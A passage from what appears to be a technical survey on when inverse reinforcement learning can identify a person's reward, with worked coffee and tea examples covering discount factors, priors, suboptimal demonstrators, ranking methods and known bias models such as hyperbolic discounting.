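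Another way to close the gap is to restrict the form of the reward. Assuming that it depends only on the state, and not on the action, cuts the 30 unknowns to 10. Fu and colleagues used this restriction in a method called adversarial IRL and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. When they disabled two of its legs, a policy from an imitation method failed completely, whereas a robot trained on the inferred reward developed a crawling gait. Their proof that the method finds the true reward, up to a constant, also requires that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. Cao and colleagues corrected and extended the conditions. When outcomes are certain in this way, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of linked states connect all the states, where two states are linked if the person could reach either of them in one step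 from the same state.

The assumption that reward does not depend on actions is plausible for a robot that should move forward, but false for the coffee drinker, because taste depends on the drink chosen rather than the evening. An observer who made this assumption would attribute the whole −0.8 to tiredness, estimate the penalty for a tired morning at 0.89 instead of 2, and predict that the person would choose decaf half the time.

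A looser restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the time, distance and hills on a route. A model with four weights may fail to fit 20 probabilities, in which case the observer can discover that it is wrong. But the data may not be enough to determine even a few weights. For example, if "drank coffee" and "woke up tired" always occur together, as they do with ordinary coffee, the observer can infer only a combination of their weights from the policy.

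### The same reward in two settings

Serving the decaf is an experiment that could settle the matter. If the person now takes coffee on 73% of evenings, its taste must be worth 1. Since the advantage of ordinary coffee was −0.8, a tired morning must be worth −1.8/0.9 = −2.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in two environments is typically enough to identify that reward up to a constant. Each environment leaves its own set of possible rewards, and the true one belongs to both. With 10 states and 3 actions, equating the two formulas for the reward gives 30 equations in 20 unknown values. The environments must differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second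 changes the reward in the same way. The decaf experiment does not fully meet this condition because mornings and evenings alternate with either kind of coffee, so the observer still cannot tell whether the person enjoys evenings more than mornings.

Instead of changing the environment, the observer can watch two people who want the same things but discount the future differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea, with experts who share a reward but may differ in both transitions and discount factors. Suppose a second coffee drinker has a γ of 0.5 and chooses coffee half the time. If c is the advantage of coffee's taste and x the cost of a tired morning, then

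c − 0.9x = −0.8 and c − 0.5x = 0,

which gives c = 1 and x = 2. The calculation assumes that the two people have exactly the same tastes and that the observer knows both discount factors.

The estimate of x also becomes fragile when the two people have similar values of γ. If the second γ were 0.85, the log-odds would be −0.8 and −0.7, and the estimate would be their difference divided by 0.05. An error of 0.05 in either log-odds would then shift the estimate by 1, which is half the true size of x. Errors that large would be ordinary even after about 1,900 evenings. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations can have a unique solution and still greatly magnify small errors. Rawat and Rust cite work by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour in which the error in the reward depends on the angles between the environments' transition laws.

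A deadline can provide the same kind of information as a second environment. If a task ends at a known time with a known final reward, the person's last choice doesn't depend on unknown future rewards, and earlier choices show how behaviour changes as the future gets longer. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these choices determine the reward, provided it stays the same over time. In their example, state A leads to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B. The person can return to A in two steps or three, and a horizon of seven steps is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. If every round trip took an even number of steps, as it does for the coffee drinker, one could raise the reward in half of the states and lower it in the other half without affecting any choice.

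### Beliefs and the discount factor

All of these methods assume that the person's expectations match the real transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Without this assumption, each of the 30 state-action pairs would have nine free probabilities for the next state, adding 270 unknowns to a problem that already had too many.

The decaf experiment depends entirely on this assumption. A person who doesn't believe the label will expect another bad night and avoid the new coffee as often as the old one. An observer who thinks the person knows the new coffee is harmless will conclude that the person dislikes the taste. Rawat and Rust note that "model-free" IRL methods, which use recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities, still make the same assumption implicitly. When the reward is known, an observer can sometimes infer beliefs instead, as Anderson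 and colleagues did with professional tennis players.

The discount factor, γ, is also unknown. Abbring and Daljord restate an older result that for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward fits the data, and that this reward is unique once the observer has fixed the reward of the anchor. Researchers therefore often pick a plausible value, such as 0.95. To estimate γ, they need something that affects the future without affecting the present reward. For example, Abbring and Daljord describe data on American prescription drug insurance in which patients paid 25% of further costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% until it reached $5,726. Patients who ignore the future cut back only after passing $2,510, while those who look ahead start earlier. If a drug is equally useful at two levels of spending below $2,510, any difference in how often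 patients buy it at those levels is evidence about γ.

Many applied researchers had thought that one such restriction was enough to determine γ. Abbring and Daljord prove that in general it leaves a discrete set of possible values, with only finitely many below any limit short of 1. They construct a case with three states and two actions in which 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data equally well. A person who cares little about a large future difference can respond in the same way as one who cares a lot about a small difference. A reward ten steps away keeps 60% of its weight when γ is 0.95, but about 0.002% when γ is 0.34. In some problems γ is unique, including those where the person decides when to stop or when to start afresh. People who overweight the present have a second discount parameter, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds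 that at least two restrictions are then necessary.

Even this depends on knowing the decision rule. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that every discount factor between 0 and 1 becomes possible again if the observer makes only weak assumptions about the noise in people's choices, instead of assuming a particular distribution.

### Predictions that survive

Some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the behaviour. If the environment does not change, shaping changes neither the best policy nor the observed one. An assistant that replaces the coffee drinker's noisy choices with tea every evening will therefore be right under all three rows of the table. So with a known decision rule, IRL can improve on a person's behaviour without identifying the reward.

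Every row also gives the same prediction if someone adds a known amount to the reward and leaves the transitions alone, because the shaping terms cancel as before. If a café offers the person a discount worth 0.5 on each cup of ordinary coffee, that coffee's advantage rises from −0.8 to −0.3, and the predicted share is 43% in every row. The person's gain from the discount is also the same in every row, because the discount doesn't change the unknown potential.

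With a proportional change, however, the predictions differ. If a weaker brew halved the reward of drinking coffee but kept the person awake just as long, the predicted share would be 21% using the first row and 40% using the second. Kalouptsidi and colleagues, quoted by Rawat and Rust, describe results of this kind as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". Changes to the transitions are usually harder to handle, but Rawat and Rust report that observing several environments with linearly independent transition matrices can make a reward transferable even when it is not fully identified.

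### Two traditions with the same equations

Econometricians encountered these problems before computer scientists did. Their dynamic discrete choice models from the 1980s describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options, such as keeping an old engine or replacing it. Kang showed through two derivations that the same formulas underlie maximum causal entropy IRL, a leading machine-learning method, so the two fields differ more in how they handle the missing information than in their formulas.

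Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning. Economists mostly have records of choices they did not arrange, and they want to predict the effect of a new tax or price, so they treat identification as their central problem. They state and defend their anchor, discount factor and assumption about beliefs. Reinforcement learning researchers usually have a simulator that can produce as much data as they like, and their main concern is whether an algorithm finds a good policy in the time available.

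IRL inherited much of this second outlook. Its early algorithms added a rule for choosing one reward from the many that fit. Ng and Russell preferred a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Maximum entropy methods choose the least committed policy that matches the average features of the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching these averages is enough to imitate the person, although it does not determine the weights. Imitation is adequate for many engineering tasks. Rawat and Rust attribute the success of one study of taxi routes in Shanghai to the predictability of a road network and to the study's aim of reproducing observed journeys rather than predicting new ones. They warn that a self-driving car trained on a reward from city traffic may fail in the countryside if the reward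 encodes how city traffic moves.

Economists' assumptions can be wrong too, but economists sometimes test them directly. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, including the one on serial fiction, in which a model estimated on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour. Such a result supports the assumptions only for changes like the one in the experiment, because two reward functions can predict the same response to one change but different responses to another.

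Both traditions normally assume that people optimise, apart from some noise or unobserved whims. Rawat and Rust doubt this because if a program can beat every human at chess, humans are evidently not perfect optimisers. They find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people with limited rationality, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from false beliefs.

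## How much can priors over rewards and over rationality do?

How strongly behaviour favours one reward over another depends on the observer's prior over planners. Suppose the tea drinker's β is either 1 or −1, and the rewards of the two drinks differ by 1, in either direction. Let q be the probability that β is positive. Someone who prefers tea will take it 73% of the time only if β is positive, so the probability of this policy is q given a preference for tea and 1 − q given a preference for coffee. The behaviour therefore favours tea by a factor of q/(1 − q), which is undefined until the observer chooses q. The factor is 19 if q is 0.95 and 1 if q is 0.5.

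### Odds that data cannot change

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two explanations are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. Two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy give any data the same probability, so this ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at their prior value.

Suppose the observer initially assigns a probability of 0.95 to β being positive and 0.9 to the person preferring tea, and treats the two as independent. The table shows how the probabilities of the four combinations change after ten mornings, with tea on seven, and then after ten million mornings, with tea on 73%.

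| β | Preferred drink | Predicted share of tea | Prior | After 10 mornings | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | 73% | 0.855 | 0.9912 | 0.9942 |
| 1 | Coffee | 27% | 0.095 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| −1 | Tea | 27% | 0.045 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| −1 | Coffee | 73% | 0.005 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |

Ten mornings of data make the two middle rows very unlikely. The sensible pair in the top row starts out 171 times as probable as its sign flip in the bottom row (0.855 against 0.005), and this ratio is the same in every column. The data still raise the probability that the person prefers tea from 0.9 to 0.994, but they cannot raise it further.

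Whether odds of 171 to 1 are good enough depends on the stakes. Serving tea is worthwhile on average if the harm from a wrong drink is less than 171 times the benefit of a right one. That surely holds for drinks, but it may not hold for an irreversible medical treatment.

The odds are also much weaker when the behaviour is surprising. The figure of 171 is the product of the odds that β is positive (19 to 1) and the odds that the person prefers tea (9 to 1). If the person had instead taken coffee 73% of the time, the two priors would have supported different explanations, and the odds that the person prefers coffee would have been 19 to 9, or about 2 to 1. An observer who started out 99% sure that the person prefers tea would conclude, at about 5 to 1, that the person was choosing against that preference. Yet observers most need to tell a bias from a preference when behaviour is surprising,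 such as when someone who we think wants to save overspends.

The observer cannot get q from other people's choices, because each of those people could also have a sign flip. Yet people do judge one another's wants and errors, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They also consider getting a prior over planners from the theory that many biases are the best use of a limited brain in our ancestors' environments. They expect this to be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it would equate human goals with the goals of evolution.

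### Simple rewards under a known planner

A preference for simplicity could not separate the planner from the reward, but it can do more if the observer already knows the planner. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that may change from one time step to the next. They assume that the person follows the maximum entropy rule, which gives Boltzmann choices with β = 1, and that the observer knows the transitions. Their main test problem is a grid of 25 cells with five actions and 50 time steps, so the reward consists of 6,250 numbers. Even a perfectly known policy leaves 1,250 of them undetermined, one for each cell at each step.

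One of their priors is that the reward seldom changes. An agent might explore the grid, become thirsty and look for water, and then go home, which requires only two changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, checking how far a single reward can explain the policy. Where it no longer can, the algorithm records a change and starts again from there. They prove that it finds the fewest changes that fit the policy and that it runs in polynomial time.

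This guarantee does not cover the reward itself, because several rewards may fit the same stretch of time and the algorithm may pick any of them. The true reward may also have changed more often than the behaviour requires. Finding the number of changes also takes far more runs of the same 50 steps than anyone could record from one person. In ten trials with five true changes each, the algorithm found all five from the exact policy, but needed eight million recorded runs to find them from samples. With one million runs it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1, because a history with fewer changes still fitted within the margin of error.

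Their other prior is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer does not need to know in advance. If the rewards at the 50 steps form the columns of a matrix, the number of features is the rank of that matrix. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. This standard approximation favours low rank but does not always find the minimum.

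They then tested whether the inferred reward carried over to a grid with new barriers. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to behaviour generated under the true reward, so values closer to zero are better. The ideal policy scored −1.250, the policy from their reward −1.252, and a policy that copied the old behaviour −1.285. Policies from the rewards inferred by two older methods scored −1.324 and −1.355, worse than copying. A well-chosen prior can therefore determine whether the inferred reward helps or hurts in a new setting, at least when the prior is true and the person follows the assumed rule.

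Both priors depend on the maximum entropy rule. A reward and its negative change at the same times and have the same rank, so neither prior can distinguish them. The zero reward never changes and has rank 0, so it is the simplest reward under both priors. Only the maximum entropy rule excludes it here, because under that rule someone with zero reward would choose all actions equally often. If the observer also allowed the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, the zero reward would fit any behaviour and both priors would select it.

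### Priors from earlier tasks

An observer can learn a prior from what people wanted in the past instead of guessing that rewards are simple. Bayesian methods from around 2012 already shared a prior among several tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to learn one specifically for use in new tasks. The method looks for good starting values for the parameters of a neural network that computes rewards from images. For each earlier task, it adjusts the network to fit a few demonstrations, checks how well the adjusted reward predicts other demonstrations of the same task, and changes the starting values to improve those predictions. In a new task, the observer begins with these values and makes only a few adjustments, which keeps the parameters of the inferred reward close to them. In a linear model,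 this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior around the starting values, although Xu and colleagues call that a coarse approximation for deep networks.

The tests used simulated houses, where an agent had to reach an object or carry it somewhere else. After training on 1,004 earlier tasks, and with five demonstrations of each new one, the method inferred rewards that led to success in 77% of new tasks in familiar houses and 83% in unfamiliar ones. A network trained without the earlier tasks reached 65% and 77%. Training one network on the average of all the earlier tasks and then adjusting it did worse than starting from scratch, reaching 61% and 73%.

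In a simpler navigation game, the network without a prior caught up once it had 20 or more demonstrations, as expected if the prior makes up for a shortage of data. But an observer of biased behaviour needs a prior that still helps when data are unlimited.

Whether a learned prior can do this depends on how the observer interpreted the earlier tasks. Xu and colleagues assume that the earlier demonstrators followed the maximum entropy rule and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose everyone in the earlier tasks took the nearest drink because they were half asleep. Under the maximum entropy rule, the observer would infer that people like nearby drinks, and the learned prior would carry this inferred preference into every new task. The prior can be no better than the assumed planner unless the observer knows the earlier rewards from some other source.

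Language models are a more recent source of candidate rewards. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use one to write reward functions as code, with an evolutionary search that selects and improves the programs that best explain an expert's behaviour. They report highly accurate rewards on three benchmarks, which involve simulated robots, a grid world and Android apps. The search covers only programs the language model is likely to write, so the model in effect supplies a prior over rewards.

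Such a prior might well make sign flips less probable, since human text contains much about what people want. The prior would also contain common opinions about which choices are mistakes, and these could be wrong for a particular person. Benchmarks with expert demonstrations do not test this. People can read code, so a reviewer could spot a program that rewards someone for missing their pills.

### A limit on how much people lose

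A full prior over planners requires a probability for every way of making mistakes. It is easier to assume only a limit on how much reward the person loses compared with the best policy, without describing how the losses arise. The feasible set then contains every reward under which the person's losses stay within the limit. (Near-optimality can also serve more loosely as the starting point for a planner that an algorithm goes on to learn from data.)

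No such limit can exclude a constant reward, such as zero. Under a constant reward, all actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal and no policy loses any reward.

Suppose that, for the tea drinker, the advantage of tea over coffee is between −1 and 1. If tea is better by x, the person loses an average of 0.27x per morning by sometimes choosing coffee, and if coffee is better by x, they lose an average of 0.73x by often choosing tea. The table shows the preferences that remain possible under various limits on this average loss.

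| Largest average loss allowed | Strongest preference for coffee that fits | Strongest preference for tea that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.27 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the person might not prefer tea. A stricter limit on loss rules out strong preferences for either drink. At a limit of zero, the observer must conclude that the person values both drinks equally, because someone with a preference would lose something by drinking both.

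### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Observing several people with the same reward but different skill can narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows an upper limit on how much reward each of the others loses. For example, if an expert always takes tea, and a novice always takes coffee and is known to lose at most 0.2 per morning, then tea is better than coffee by between 0 and 0.2. The expert's behaviour alone would allow any advantage up to 1.

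Poiani and colleagues prove that, in general, each extra demonstrator can only limit how much worse the actions the expert avoids can be. A demonstrator adds nothing if they behave exactly like the expert or if their limit is so loose that every reward satisfies it. None of them puts a lower limit above zero on the expert's advantage, so the constant reward remains possible. The ambiguity from potential shaping also remains, because the limits apply only to differences between actions.

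Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers, who range from amateurs to professionals. A team could estimate its drivers' differences in skill from lap times only because it already knows that they want to go fast. In general, an observer must already know something about the reward to say how much of it a novice loses.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared bound ε on their average loss, with later steps discounted, and the observer keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator meets their bound. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. This rules out the zero reward but still allows the constant reward, which gives every pair an equal share.

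Their guarantees assume that the declared bounds are true for the rewards the observer is looking for. Adding a demonstrator then never removes a correct reward, and it shrinks the set exactly when some reward in the set would make the new demonstrator lose more than their bound, ε. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on state-action pairs that nobody has tried before, and ε is below α divided by the number of pairs already tried. With 100 pairs already tried and α = 20%, ε would have to be below 0.002. Rewards that add up to 1 are tiny on average, so this is less strict than it sounds.

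To measure what is left, Kim and colleagues ask how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any remaining reward. They prove that this loss is at most ε plus the distance between optimal behaviour and the closest average of the demonstrators' behaviour. For the tea drinker with ε = 0.27, the distance is 0.54, so the loss is at most 0.81. The actual figure in the table above is 0.37, the strongest preference for coffee that still fits.

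Another of their theorems allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, as long as at least one of them rules out each seriously wrong reward. To do so, that demonstrator must fall short of the optimal policy by almost exactly their declared bound under some correct reward, and by more than the bound under the wrong one. The wrong reward is then inconsistent with the bound and can be excluded. So the bounds must be nearly exact as well as true, and the demonstrators must make sufficiently different mistakes.

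Even if the demonstrators did perfectly on this measure, the constant reward would remain in the feasible set, because no policy loses anything under it. Kim and colleagues therefore add a baseline policy that they assume is much worse than the demonstrators, such as choosing at random. They then select the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over the baseline. For the tea drinker, who chooses tea more than half the time, this is the reward with the strongest feasible preference for tea. The bounds alone allowed a preference for either drink, so the choice between them comes entirely from the assumption that the person does better than chance. In a single choice between two drinks, this is the same as assuming that β is positive.

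One experiment used a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcuts, and each simulated demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. The optimal policy under the inferred reward had a loss of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method, the loss stayed near 0.55, because that method assigns high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past any given shortcut.

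Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with 64% with one demonstrator. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, less than the 50% a constant reward would achieve.

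In both experiments, whenever one person made a mistake, someone else avoided it. People who share a bias cannot correct one another in this way. If all 20 demonstrators had missed the same shortcut, a reward for walking past it would have satisfied every bound.

A single bound that is too low can rule out the true reward. The observer cannot detect this error by checking whether any reward satisfies all the bounds, because the constant reward always does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance. This requires an independent way to measure performance.

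Other methods give each demonstrator a separate β and estimate it together with the reward. If Ann takes tea 88% of the time and Ben 73%, their log-odds are 2 and 1, so if they have the same reward, Ann's β must be twice as large as Ben's. If Carl also has that reward but takes tea 27% of the time, his β must have the opposite sign. The observer can't tell whether Carl is choosing against the reward or Ann and Ben are. Assuming that the majority is right would settle this, but the observer would then mistake any bias most people share for a preference.

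### Ranked demonstrations

An observer who cannot say how much each demonstrator loses may still know who did better. Methods that learn from rankings often use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a demonstration with return G₁ ranks above one with return G₂ with probability

exp(G₁) / [exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)].

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to the person who ranks the demonstrations. If the reward were constant, any two demonstrations of equal length would be equally likely to rank higher. If it were the negative of the true reward, the order would tend to be reversed. A consistent ranking is therefore evidence against both of these rewards, if the person ranking tends to put the better demonstration first.

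Rankings can also imply that some behaviour would be better than the best demonstration. Suppose someone ranks a week with five cups of tea and two of coffee above a week with two of tea and five of coffee. If the reward for a week is the sum of the rewards for its drinks, a week with seven cups of tea would be better still, though nobody has demonstrated it. That conclusion would be wrong if the person likes some variety and wants no more than five cups of tea.

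Brown and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation in T-REX (2019). Its successor, D-REX (2020), replaces the human judge by adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator's policy and ranking the noisier versions lower. That is reasonable if random changes make the behaviour worse, but when the demonstrator makes a systematic error, the noisier versions can be better. If a forgetful person never takes their evening pill, a noisier copy of their policy would sometimes take it. D-REX would still rank the noisier evenings lower, and would learn a reward that favours skipping the pill.

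Kim and colleagues point out two further limits of ranking methods. Existing theory guarantees only that the result improves on the demonstrations, not that it recovers the right rewards. Rankings are also unavailable when demonstrators are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which both a ranking method and a maximum entropy method always have at least a fixed amount of error, while the upper bound on their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small.

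### People who are still learning

A different restriction is that people learn from experience, like the child who first ate the cricket and later settled on the cupcake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems under this restriction. In its setting, a learner acts repeatedly and sees the reward of each action, while an observer sees only the actions.

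They begin with the weak assumption that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average loss of reward per step falls to zero in the long run, however it achieves this. An observer can then easily find good behaviour by assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's latest action and 0 to all others. Acting on this reward means repeating what the learner has just done. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 above the limit on the learner's total loss, or at most the number of states above it if the observer repeats the latest action in each state. The inferred reward is a version of the greedy explanation, since it merely describes the behaviour, and it leads to good decisions only because the learner is sure to end up making them.

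The same assumption can identify at most the best action. If a learner takes tea every morning, tea may be worth 1 and coffee 0, or the two may be worth the same. The learner has no regret in either case. Any estimate of the rewards must be far from at least one of these possibilities, so the worst-case total error grows in proportion to the number of mornings. The constant reward again fits the behaviour, because choosing between equal options causes no regret.

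To recover the sizes of rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and that its estimates of the rewards converge to the true values. This learner never stops taking inferior options, so the observer can count all its choices, including the early ones, and apply the log-odds formula. Suppose the tea drinker moves to a country with unfamiliar drinks, chooses at random for 100 mornings and then takes tea 73% of the time. After 1,000 mornings, tea makes up about 71% of all choices, which gives log-odds of 0.88. After 10,000 mornings the log-odds are 0.98, close to the long-run value of 0.99.

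If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error provably grows only slightly faster than that, so the average error falls to zero. The constants in this guarantee get worse when some actions are rare, because the observer then has few choices from which to estimate how bad those actions are. When there are several states, the method still doesn't determine their values.

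These guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the learner's mistakes fade. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that perfect Boltzmann choice requires exact estimates of the reward, which is inconsistent with people's limited reasoning, and they leave more realistic learners to future work. Someone who keeps forgetting the evening pill for years has not learned in this sense, so none of the guarantees applies to them.

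## Does a known model of the bias solve the problem?

A bias model describes one systematic error precisely enough to predict the resulting behaviour. An observer who has such a model need not assume that mistakes are small or fade with experience. If someone forgets a pill every evening for years, for example, the model would include the forgetting.

Hyperbolic discounting is a well-studied example. The standard model discounts exponentially, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ. Under hyperbolic discounting, a delayed amount is worth

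value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k is the strength of the impatience. Suppose k is 0.2 per day. Then $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about 92, and the person prefers to take $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7, or 14.3, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2, or 15.3, so the person now prefers to wait for the larger sum. If nothing binds them to that choice, they will change their mind five days before the first payment, when both are worth 50. An exponential discounter never does this, because an extra 30 days of delay multiplies both values by γ³⁰ and leaves their order alone.

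The observer puts these values into the Boltzmann formula in place of the usual Q-values. With β = 1 per dollar, the person chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow more than 99.9% of the time, and the later $110 over $100 in 30 days 73% of the time. The probability of making both choices is about 0.73. Under exponential discounting with any γ and any positive β, it is at most 0.5, because one of the two choices always goes against the discounted values. Ten such pairs of choices would favour the hyperbolic model over the exponential one by a factor of more than 40.

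### Giving in and taking a detour

The formula doesn't specify what people expect of themselves. A naive planner assumes that their later self will keep today's preferences, while a sophisticated planner expects those preferences to change and plans accordingly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate the difference with two people on their way to lunch. Alice, a naive planner, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop. When she reaches the shop, the donut is available immediately and the café is still some way off, so she goes in. Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar preferences, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their behaviour therefore indicates which kind of planner each of them is.

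Suppose the donut shop is three steps from the start, and the café is six steps away by the short route and eight by the detour. The table shows the ratio of the café's value to the donut's, before discounting, needed to produce each behaviour without noise.

| k per step | Alice sets out for the café and gives in | Beth takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 1.38 to 1.60 | Impossible |
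| 0.5 | 1.60 to 2.50 | 2.00 to 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.75 to 4.00 | 2.25 to 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.86 to 7.00 | 2.43 to 7.00 |

Alice's preference at the start sets the lower limit, and her preference at the shop door sets the upper limit. In every case where her behaviour is possible, the café is worth more to her than the donut she ate. An observer who ignored the bias would have to treat her route as noise, and would probably conclude from her lunch that she prefers donuts.

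The strength of her preference is much less certain, because a mild preference with weak impatience (low k) explains her walk as well as a strong preference with strong impatience (high k). Observing her at different distances can narrow this down. If Alice also gives in when the café is only one step beyond the donut shop, k must be above 2/3, and at k = 1 the café must be worth between 1.75 and 2 donuts.

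All of this takes the undiscounted values to be what Alice really wants, which is a normative assumption.

### Comparing the model with people's judgements

Evans and colleagues put several such explanations into one Bayesian model. The unknowns are the person's reward for each restaurant, their beliefs about which ones are open, k, the amount of noise, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. All of these have uniform priors over limited ranges, and the program computes the posterior by going through a grid of combinations.

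If a person may hold false beliefs, their behaviour has more possible explanations. Suppose Beth's longer route passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

In one test, the same person went to lunch three times, eating at a donut shop twice and taking the detour to the café once. The model with time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. The version without it inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the detour only as noise. The 0.59 would be higher if the prior made high noise less probable.

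Evans and colleagues then asked people to make the same inferences. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier lunch choices that suggested the walker liked the café, and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation as an explanation for Alice's route and to avoiding temptation as an explanation for Beth's.

The second experiment left out the earlier lunches and the assurance about information, and 71 people wrote their own explanations. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For each route, the model's three leading explanations were the same as the participants'. It also rated temptation lower, because that explanation works only for a narrow range of rewards, as in the table above.

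In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% judged that the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but given the reported margin of 7 percentage points, it is also compatible with an even split. The result still counts against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most, which would have led nearly everyone to answer "donuts".

These experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's. They can't show whether those inferences are correct, because the walkers were drawings on a grid with no true preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than people's inferences. Still, the match is some evidence that people share assumptions about how others err, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued they must.

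### False beliefs about consequences, and risk

A person can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy and colleagues (2018) worked on inferring people's beliefs about dynamics from their behaviour. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, considered people who give feedback on a robot but have biased beliefs about how it works. They warn that a method that assumes those beliefs are correct can misjudge what the person wants.

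The decaf experiment shows how beliefs and rewards trade off. Someone drinks the new decaf on 31% of evenings, which gives log-odds of −0.8. Let c be the advantage of its taste, let 2 be the cost of a tired morning, and let q be the probability the person assigns to being tired after drinking it. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1,

c − 0.9 × q × 2 = −0.8.

If the person is sure the label is wrong (q = 1), c is 1 and they like the taste. If they think the label is equally likely to be right or wrong (q = 0.5), c is 0.1. If they fully trust the label (q = 0), c is −0.8 and they dislike the taste. Even with a correct model of false belief, the observer can't tell whether the person likes the coffee unless something else reveals q.

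Attitudes to risk raise a similar difficulty. Skalse lists work by Singh and colleagues (2018) on risk-sensitive people, along with the model of Evans and colleagues, as attempts to make IRL's assumptions more realistic. Suppose someone's reward for gaining r dollars is r, but a bias makes them choose as if it were log(1 + r). They will take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100, because log 41 is 3.7 and half of log 101 is 2.3. An unbiased person whose reward is log(1 + r) would make the same choice. The observer can therefore infer only the transformed reward, and must know the transformation to undo it.

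### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a known bias can be an advantage to the observer rather than just a nuisance to correct for. They used simulated people, because nobody can assign a real person a bias or check an inferred reward against the true one.

A rational planner calculates the value of each state by considering every available action. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averages over the possible next states, and keeps the highest result. It repeats this calculation until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational planner by changing one part of the calculation at a time.

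| Part changed | Planner | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann | Better actions are only more likely |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Outcomes seem more predictable than they are, or less |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem too likely, or bad ones do |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses get a separate weight |
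| Sum of rewards | Extremal | The best moment matters more than the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | γ is too low |
| Discounting | Myopic planning | Nothing beyond a fixed number of steps counts |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Rewards lose value quickly at first and slowly later |

The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Only three of the states carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the planner exactly and updated a prior over the candidates by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

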